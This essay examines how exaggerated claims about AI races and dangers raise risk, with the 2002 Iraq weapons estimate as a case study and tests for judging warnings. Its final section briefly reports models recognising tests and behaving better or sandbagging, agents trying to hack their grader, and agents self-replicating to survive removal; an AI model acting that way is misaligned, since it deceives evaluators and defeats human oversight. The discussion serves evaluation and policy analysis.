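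Their model clarifies how beliefs about a rival can increase danger. Two states have fixed research capabilities, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win the race and use the technology. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability that it avoids a disaster, which would harm both states equally. "Enmity", also from 0 to 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins and uses the technology successfully.

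In the model, if both states know the gap in their capabilities and the slightest lead decides the race, the winner's safety equals that gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, safety is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If a false report convinced both states that the gap was only 0.09, safety would fall to 0.1 and the risk would rise to 90 per cent. Telling a leader that its rival has almost caught up could therefore be very dangerous, even if the speaker only wanted a larger budget. However, the slightest lead rarely decides a real race. The model also doesn't include lying, so it shows only what could happen if both states believed a false report.

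An honest mistake can do the same damage. During the Second World War, the American government did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Claims about a rival's intentions may matter as much as claims about its progress. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did, but neither is sure the other would ever stop. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium (a situation in which neither gains by changing course alone). With moderate trust, they might either race or stop immediately. Disaster is certain when trust is too low partly because the model assumes the risk continues as long as anyone keeps developing.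 Still, wrongly describing a rival as determined to race may remove the trust that would have allowed both sides to stop.

### When a lead looks decisive

A government that expects to fall permanently behind may attack while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Schmidt and Wang had both warned Washington about Chinese AI, and so helped spread the fear that makes such attacks more likely. The paper also recalls two preventive attacks that never took place. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

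An AI lead does not have to be decisive to provoke an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another, because the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if Fearon is right.

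According to Patell and Guest, a rival might hold back because it doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Americans, mostly talking to other Americans, have given reasons to drop all three doubts. Aschenbrenner argued that the advantage would be decisive, companies tell investors that powerful AI is near, and the Trump administration has made "global dominance" its goal.

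Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely. They find it more likely that a country would attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If so, exaggerating how quickly China is catching up could endanger China more than exaggerating the American lead endangers the United States. The risk may be small in both cases, but it should count heavily against making a false claim because such a war could do enormous harm.

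### Safety standards and false alarms

Claims about a race can also give developers a reason to take fewer precautions. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race might encourage people to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Players' position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, while their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their later choices. The result suggests that telling a careful developer it is behind could make it less careful, although people playing a simple game may behave differently from AI engineers.

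In some models, how a country responds to being behind depends on its relationship with its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if the rivalry is moderate or the country is not very capable. Exaggerating both a rival's lead and its hostility could therefore do more harm than exaggerating only its lead.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of using a supposed arms race to justify lower standards for military AI. They point out that a real arms race did not stop American nuclear engineers from developing strict ways of measuring risk. Chauncey Starr, one of the founders of the field, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, and preferably far fewer.

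A speaker who raises too many false alarms can also make a true one less convincing. Suppose one in ten suspected dangers is real, and a careful speaker warns about 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Half of her warnings are correct. If she starts to warn about 50 per cent of the harmless ones, only one warning in six is correct. A government that acts when it thinks the chance of danger is at least one in four would have acted on her warnings before, but would now ignore them, including the correct ones.

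The historical evidence that exaggeration damages credibility is mixed. The Pentagon's plan to fake a hit probably made it easier to believe that the real hit of 1984 was fake. If Wohlstetter was right, the missile gap also made critics too ready to dismiss later warnings about Soviet forces. But belief in the missile gap spread just as analysts were discovering that the bomber gap was false. Some audiences forget quickly, and the people who lose credibility are not always the ones who raised the false alarm.

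### Whether catastrophe justifies overstatement

Some people might accept these drawbacks and still think it right to exaggerate a danger that could kill billions. If only an exaggerated warning would work, the dishonesty seems a small wrong compared with the deaths it could prevent.

The Fudenberg and Koh model of pacing partly supports this argument, because its firms care only about their own profits. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 4 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. A constant yearly risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits in the same way as slower growth. The firms are therefore better off going slowly together only if racing carries a risk above 6 per cent a year. If the risk is 3 per cent, they would rather race, although the rest of humanity might strongly prefer them to slow down. A campaigner who convinced them that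 the risk was 8 per cent would lead them to slow down, bringing their choice closer to what everyone else wanted.

However, developers usually know more about their technology than the campaigner does, so they would be hard to fool. A law could also make firms slow down, or pay for the harm they might cause others, without anyone believing a false number.

If the danger is that large, an honest figure should be frightening enough. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Many people find such small probabilities hard to take seriously. A speaker can still describe the disaster vividly, as Harold Urey did in 1946, or urge people to plan for the worst case, without pretending that it is likely.

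Exaggeration may also encourage states to race rather than pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whether a pause is in a state's interest also depends on how much the winner of the race would gain. A campaigner who makes AI sound more powerful may make both the catastrophe and the gain from winning look larger, and some governments will focus more on the gain.

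People who want the opposite policy could use the same excuse. Someone who sincerely believes that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe could use it to justify exaggerating China's progress. If both camps exaggerate, the public hears that AI is too dangerous to build and also that it is vital to build it first, with little honest information for choosing between the two policies.

Starr, whom Khlaaf and West cite, thought that in a democracy experts should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. An expert who overstates a risk to get the decision they think is right takes that decision away from the public.

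Some overstatement is easier to excuse. If listeners always halve alarming figures, a speaker who doubles hers may leave them with the right number, though she will mislead anyone who takes her literally. A person who smells smoke in a theatre can reasonably shout that there is a fire before she has seen one, because leaving takes the audience only a few minutes and they will soon learn the truth. A campaigner for an AI treaty has less excuse, because she has time to explain the evidence and is asking for measures that could delay medical research by years or worsen relations between nuclear powers.

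## How to tell a sound warning from a tactical one

A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a danger is real, but it does affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous. Its developer enjoys publicity, and would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and the developer would warn about 270 of them. It would also warn about 420 of the 700 harmless ones. Of those 690 warnings, 270 would be about dangerous models, so a listener who hears a warning should put the chance of danger at about 39 per cent.

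That is a small rise from 30 per cent, because the developer wanted publicity and warned about many harmless models too. If it had warned about only 10 per cent of the harmless models, the same warning would have raised the chance to 79 per cent. A warning is worthless as evidence if the speaker would give it equally often whether or not the danger was real. It would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to warn about harmless models than dangerous ones, and few motives would lead anyone to do that. This developer's silence would be more informative than its warning, because it would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent.

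Now suppose the developer also shelves the model for a year, as it would with 40 per cent of the dangerous models it warns about and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves 108 dangerous models and 21 harmless ones, so the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 84 per cent. This result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. A sincere but nervous developer might shelve 20 per cent of the harmless models, and then the chance would be only 56 per cent, even though shelving a model would cost the developer just as much.

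Nobody knows the real percentages, but an outsider can look for signs of whether the speaker would have said or done the same thing if there had been no danger.

### Six tests

The most useful evidence is an independent evaluation of the grounds for the warning. Its value depends on who chose the evaluators, what they could see, whether they could publish without permission, and whether they tested the claim itself or something easier. The British tests of Mythos, for example, confirmed that it could take over weakly defended networks but did not show whether it could break into a bank's network. Evaluation can also fail because the evaluators share the speaker's assumptions or hope for more work from the same client.

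Another test is whether someone who did not believe the warning would have made the same sacrifice. A company worried only about lawsuits might have paused its work as OpenAI did in 2026, but few people would give up shares they already owned over a danger they did not believe in. A warning that passes this test may still be mistaken, because sincere people are often wrong.

Speakers who adjust the facts to suit their listeners usually leave a record. An outsider can compare what a company tells legislators with what it tells customers and investors, and with what its leaders said before they had anything to sell. A share prospectus is useful because investors can sue over false statements in it. Differences in emphasis are normal, so the outsider should look for factual claims that cannot all be true. Honest speakers also change their message when the evidence changes. In 1960, for example,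 senators distrusted the lower missile forecasts partly because they were new, but those forecasts were closer to the truth.

A claim is easier to judge if the speaker says what will happen, by when and how likely it is. A common way to score such forecasts is to count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then square the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. If a commentator gives each of ten disasters a 90 per cent chance and six occur, her average score is 0.33. Someone who had said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Scoring works badly for a catastrophe that can happen only once, and a speaker can score badly because her warning led people to prevent the disaster. Speakers can also give precise figures with almost no evidence.

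A warning is more credible when people who don't share the speaker's interest agree with it, provided they reached their view separately. If ten developers like the one in the example each examined a model independently and warned about it, the chance of danger would rise from 30 to 96 per cent. If nine of them were repeating the first, it would rise only to 39 per cent. People with no stake may know very little about the subject, so the best witness is often an expert who stands to lose if the warning is believed.

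Finally, the proposed remedy should be one that would reduce the danger if the warning were true, and that the speaker would not want anyway. Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies fits his fear of uncontrolled agents, whereas his chip controls mainly address Chinese competition. This test is the weakest guide to whether the danger exists, because people often attach a favourite policy to a real problem.

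A sincere but mistaken speaker could easily pass the tests of cost, consistency and remedy, so passing all three is much weaker evidence that a warning is sound than one good independent evaluation.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons is a rare case in which investigators later examined the secret evidence, the people who interpreted it, the speeches based on it and Iraq itself. According to the estimate, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and was developing a drone that was probably meant to spread biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion of March 2003. It found no stockpile of biological weapons, no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

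To judge whether the prewar estimate of Iraq's weapons was exaggerated, investigators had to compare it with what the analysts knew at the time. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff tried to do this in the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) by ignoring postwar discoveries until they had finished with the prewar evidence. They concluded that most of the major judgements either overstated the evidence or had no support in it. For example, the evidence showed that Iraq could make chemical and biological weapons and might have kept some old ones, but the analysts wrote that Iraq "has" such weapons.

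Under the definition used here, the analysts exaggerated, even though they believed what they wrote. The WMD Commission (2005) told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements but had not distorted the evidence. Both findings can be true because the analysts presented a strong suspicion as knowledge.

Intelligence analysts had some reason to suspect that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had repeatedly lied to inspectors since. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* calls the initial hypothesis reasonable but finds that it became a presumption, so that analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They tended to dismiss sources who denied the programmes as lying or ignorant, and to value those who confirmed them.

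Some conclusions also depended on a series of uncertain inferences. Analysts took a particular type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That became a main reason for concluding that Iraq had restarted production and stocked as much as 500 tonnes. If each of those three inferences had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the one before, the final conclusion would have had only a 34 per cent chance. The estimate did not account for this accumulated uncertainty.

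The claim about mobile biological laboratories came almost entirely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American agencies had no direct access to him. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes the commission as calling reliance on him the "primary reason" for the misjudgement of Iraq's biological programme.

Analysts sometimes believed they had several sources when they had only one. Former senior intelligence officers who reviewed the failure for the CIA found that secret reports too often described the same source in different ways (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*). The president's daily briefings had a similar effect, because frequent reports on one subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same person.

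Other countries' intelligence services agreed that Iraq had the weapons, but their agreement may not have been independent support. According to War on the Rocks, it is unsurprising that the British assessment resembled the American one, given how close the two governments were.

The disagreements were more informative. The Energy Department, whose specialists knew most about nuclear technology, doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for its nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence, which was responsible for the technical analysis of drones, thought Iraq's new drone was mainly for reconnaissance. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at all. The "most agencies" cited in the estimate's judgement on the tubes included two that collected intelligence but did not weigh all the evidence. The four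 that did weigh it were evenly split.

Outsiders also had little chance to correct the estimate. Such documents usually took three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in under three weeks after senators asked for it, and did not submit it to outside experts. A senior official said outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus". Independent inspectors did check some of the estimate's claims before the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute the estimate had listed as a suspect site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found the evidence on the tubes completely consistent with Iraq's claim that they were for artillery rockets. The CIA rejected that conclusion and suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

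### Whether officials put pressure on the analysts

The Senate Intelligence Committee examined whether political pressure had caused these errors. It found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, or that Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA had pressured them. The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion after analysts all denied that politics had altered their work.

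Critics thought this view of pressure was too narrow. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, distinguishes crude bullying from subtler signals about which conclusions officials want and how they will reward them. Interviews can uncover bullying fairly well but are much less likely to uncover the subtler signals, because people may not notice them or may not like to admit that the signals influenced them.

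The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that it "strains credulity" to think the process had not pushed analysts towards more threatening judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. That is good evidence that doubters were unwelcome, though their managers might have believed the assessment they were defending. The day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, a CIA official wrote to a colleague who doubted the main source on the mobile laboratories. The official expected war whatever the source had said.

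Several analysts told the CIA's ombudsman about "pressure from the Administration", apparently meaning repeated questions, though some did not think the questions unreasonable. The WMD Commission defended sharp questioning as a necessary part of intelligence work, and such questioning can expose weak evidence. But if officials who want a danger to look large question only the answers they dislike, analysts will keep correcting errors that understate the danger and leave those that overstate it.

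Slate noted that the investigating commission wanted 15 agencies and the president who had appointed it to accept its reforms, which gave it a reason to blame poor work more readily than politics. This motive does not show that its finding was wrong.

The analysts also seem to have been pressured on a different subject from the one they got wrong. Three Democrats on the Senate committee described how Pentagon officials pushed for a stronger link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The analysts did not change their judgements, and Kerr and colleagues later called their work on that subject perceptive. The analysts were badly wrong about weapons, but the inquiries found no such campaign on that subject.

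### What officials told the public

Three days after the agencies approved the secret estimate, the director of the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two:

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
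| Aluminium tubes | Names the Energy Department as doubting that they were for the nuclear programme | Says only that "some" specialists think they were for conventional weapons |
| Drone | Includes the Air Force's dissent | Gives only the view of "most analysts" |
| Use of biological weapons | The judgement on Iraq's biological weapons does not mention American territory | Adds "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

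The official in charge of the public paper said he avoided "we" because he did not know which organisation's name would appear on it. Officials also said they left out disagreements between agencies because publishing them might show Iraq which cover stories Americans would believe. Both explanations may be honest, but neither explains why the public paper left out how little anyone knew about the chemical stockpile.

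The added words about American territory are the most troubling. Elsewhere, the secret estimate said that Iraq would attempt attacks there if it feared that an attack threatening the regime's survival was imminent or unavoidable, or possibly for revenge. An invasion would create those conditions, but someone who had read only the public paper could not have seen that it could provoke the attacks it was meant to prevent.

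The first Senate inquiry left officials' own statements to a second phase. The commission did not examine them either. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes a footnote in the commission's report explaining that its charter did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence. The Senate committee published its findings on the statements in June 2008, five years after the invasion.

By then the committee's chairman was John D. Rockefeller, a Democrat who had helped to lead the first inquiry. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008) told the Senate that the intelligence at the time had supported many of the administration's statements, though that intelligence was flawed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, these statements included President Bush's claim in September 2002 that Iraq possessed biological and chemical weapons. Statements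 about the nuclear programme had some support but hid the disagreement between agencies.

Other statements went well beyond the intelligence. The president and the secretary of state suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership, which the intelligence did not substantiate. The president and vice president indicated that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction for attacks on the United States, although the intelligence contradicted this. In March 2003 Cheney said on television that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons", although according to the estimate Iraq was unlikely to have one before 2007. He may have meant that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

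The committee found that officials had exaggerated, but it did not judge why they had made unsupported statements, so it did not find that they had lied. It adopted the report by ten votes to five. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* quotes Christopher Bond, the committee's leading Republican, accusing Democrats of having "cherry-picked information". Democrats had often described Iraq in language similar to the officials', and the committee had chosen not to examine what members of Congress said. Rockefeller's defence was that Congress had less access to intelligence and was not the one pushing for an invasion.

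In the inquiries, investigators used different evidence to answer three questions. They compared the estimate with the reports behind it to find out whether analysts had overstated the danger. They interviewed the people involved to find out whether officials had pressured the analysts. They compared the officials' speeches with the intelligence to find out whether officials had exaggerated in public. None of these answers follows from the others, because analysts can be wrong without any pressure, and an official who hears an exaggerated estimate can exaggerate it further.

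### Methods that intelligence services use

Intelligence services already had methods that might have caught many of these errors. In 1964 Sherman Kent, whom the Senate Intelligence Committee describes as the founder of intelligence analysis as a profession, urged analysts to word their findings so that readers could tell knowledge from judgement and see how likely the analysts thought each judgement was.

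Analysts often state their confidence in a probability separately from the probability itself. A person who tosses an ordinary coin can give a 50 per cent chance of heads with high confidence. She might also say 50 per cent for a bent coin she has never seen, but her confidence would be low and a few tosses could change her estimate. Many published figures for the risk of human extinction from AI resemble the estimate for the bent coin, although people usually quote them without a statement of confidence.

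Careful sourcing means recording where each claim began and withdrawing it if the source proves unreliable. The Defense Intelligence Agency failed to withdraw a report from a known fabricator, so his claims reached both the 2002 estimate and Powell's speech at the United Nations. Anyone can check public claims the same way. In 2026 several publications described what Sam Altman had reportedly told officials in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project, but all of them were repeating one magazine investigation.

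Another method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, is associated with Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer. Analysts list the possible explanations and ask how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well cannot help to choose between them. Applied to the aluminium tubes, the method might produce this:

| Evidence | If the tubes were for uranium centrifuges | If they were for rockets |
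|---|---|---|
| They could work in a centrifuge | Expected | Possible |
| Iraq often hid such purchases behind front companies | Expected | Expected, because it bought harmless goods this way too |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Expected, as a cover story | Expected |
| They matched the size and material of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared in 1996 | Surprising, unless Iraq copied them as a disguise | Expected |

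Only the evidence in the last row strongly favours one explanation. The WMD Commission found that analysts had effectively set that evidence aside by concentrating on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges.

The method would also help identify why a company withholds an AI model. Heavy news coverage is likely whether the company fears the model, wants attention or lacks the computing power to serve customers, so the coverage does little to identify the reason. A record showing that engineers warned about the model before the marketing staff knew of it would be more useful.

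To check for deception, analysts ask whether a rival has a reason to mislead, the means to do it and control over the channel through which the information arrives. These checks might have helped with Khrushchev's missile claims, since he controlled nearly all the evidence. Analysts assessing Iraq misused the idea of deception. When they found little evidence of weapons, they said Iraq was hiding them, and the commission judged that their theory "almost could not be disproved". Before blaming deception, an analyst should say what the evidence would look like if there were nothing to hide.

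Agencies can also appoint a "red team" or a devil's advocate to attack the prevailing view. The Senate committee found that nobody had used these methods to question whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. The CIA did ask contractors to examine the tubes, but it gave them only its own information and they finished in a day. The committee considered this an example of a group reassuring itself.

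### What costly signals could add

Governments and companies could also make some of their statements about AI easier to believe. In a 2023 brief, CSET suggested ways to use each of the four kinds of costly signal that Quek tested in experiments:

- A government or company can tie its hands by publicly committing itself to test its AI models.
- It can sink costs by paying for test facilities, or a government can require developers to register and license their algorithms.
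- It can take on instalment costs by accepting long-term verification, such as accounting for how data centres use their AI chips.
- It can accept reducible costs by investing in models whose workings people can understand, an expense that it may recover later.

These signals support promises of restraint better than they support warnings. A company that builds an expensive test facility shows that it intends to test its models, but not that the models are dangerous. The facility may still help to establish whether they are dangerous if outsiders can use it and publish the results. Accounting for chips would similarly provide evidence about a rival's programme. Nobody had such evidence for the supposed Chinese AGI project of 2017.

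The brief acknowledges that companies may see costs differently from governments, and that a foreign official may misread something a company never meant as a signal. Openness can also conflict with privacy and security. CSET therefore recommends that officials discuss signals in talks with allies and competitors, and practise interpreting them in simulated crises. The Chinese and American governments could use their new AI dialogue for this. In November 2026, for example, they might have agreed on what human involvement in a military decision would look like to an observer.

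### What AI tests could not settle in 2026

Independent testing is the best of the six checks for claims about existing models, but in 2026 it had serious limits. Developers generally controlled outsiders' access to their models, and some early tests of Mythos used a weaker version than Anthropic's partners received. A developer could make its model seem more impressive by offering the strongest version, or more reassuring by giving testers less time. Testers should therefore list in their published evaluations what they asked for and did not get.

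Testers also need to know where to look. In Iraq, the inspectors had access to the country but not to everything the CIA knew. When inspections stopped in March 2003, the agency had still shared no information on 21 of the 105 sites it considered most worth checking, although its director had publicly said that it had shared everything. AI evaluators could face the same problem if a company lets them use a model but withholds records of the model's worst behaviour. Evaluators working inside the company would be better placed, as long as the company could not dismiss them.

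Many tests had also become too easy. When a model solves nearly every task, the result gives a minimum for its ability but no maximum, which is why the British institute could not say how far Mythos had exceeded the earlier trend. Harder tests are slow to make. To confirm that a task takes an expert a month, at least one expert must spend a month on it, and new models may arrive before the test is ready.

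Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may note in their written reasoning that a situation looks artificial. Such a model might behave better in the test than it would with customers, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, and either would make it look safer than it is. Models can also appear more capable than they are. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hack the program grading them, and a model that succeeded could get a high score without the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare them with records of ordinary use, but they cannot be certain that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

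Nobody can directly test a forecast about models that do not exist yet, but evaluators can test some of the steps it depends on. To take over the internet, for example, AI agents would have to copy themselves and survive attempts to remove them. If the best agents repeatedly failed to survive removal on a well-defended test network, that would be a reason to think the danger was further off. The warning would deserve more weight if they began to succeed, even if it came from someone who could profit from it.
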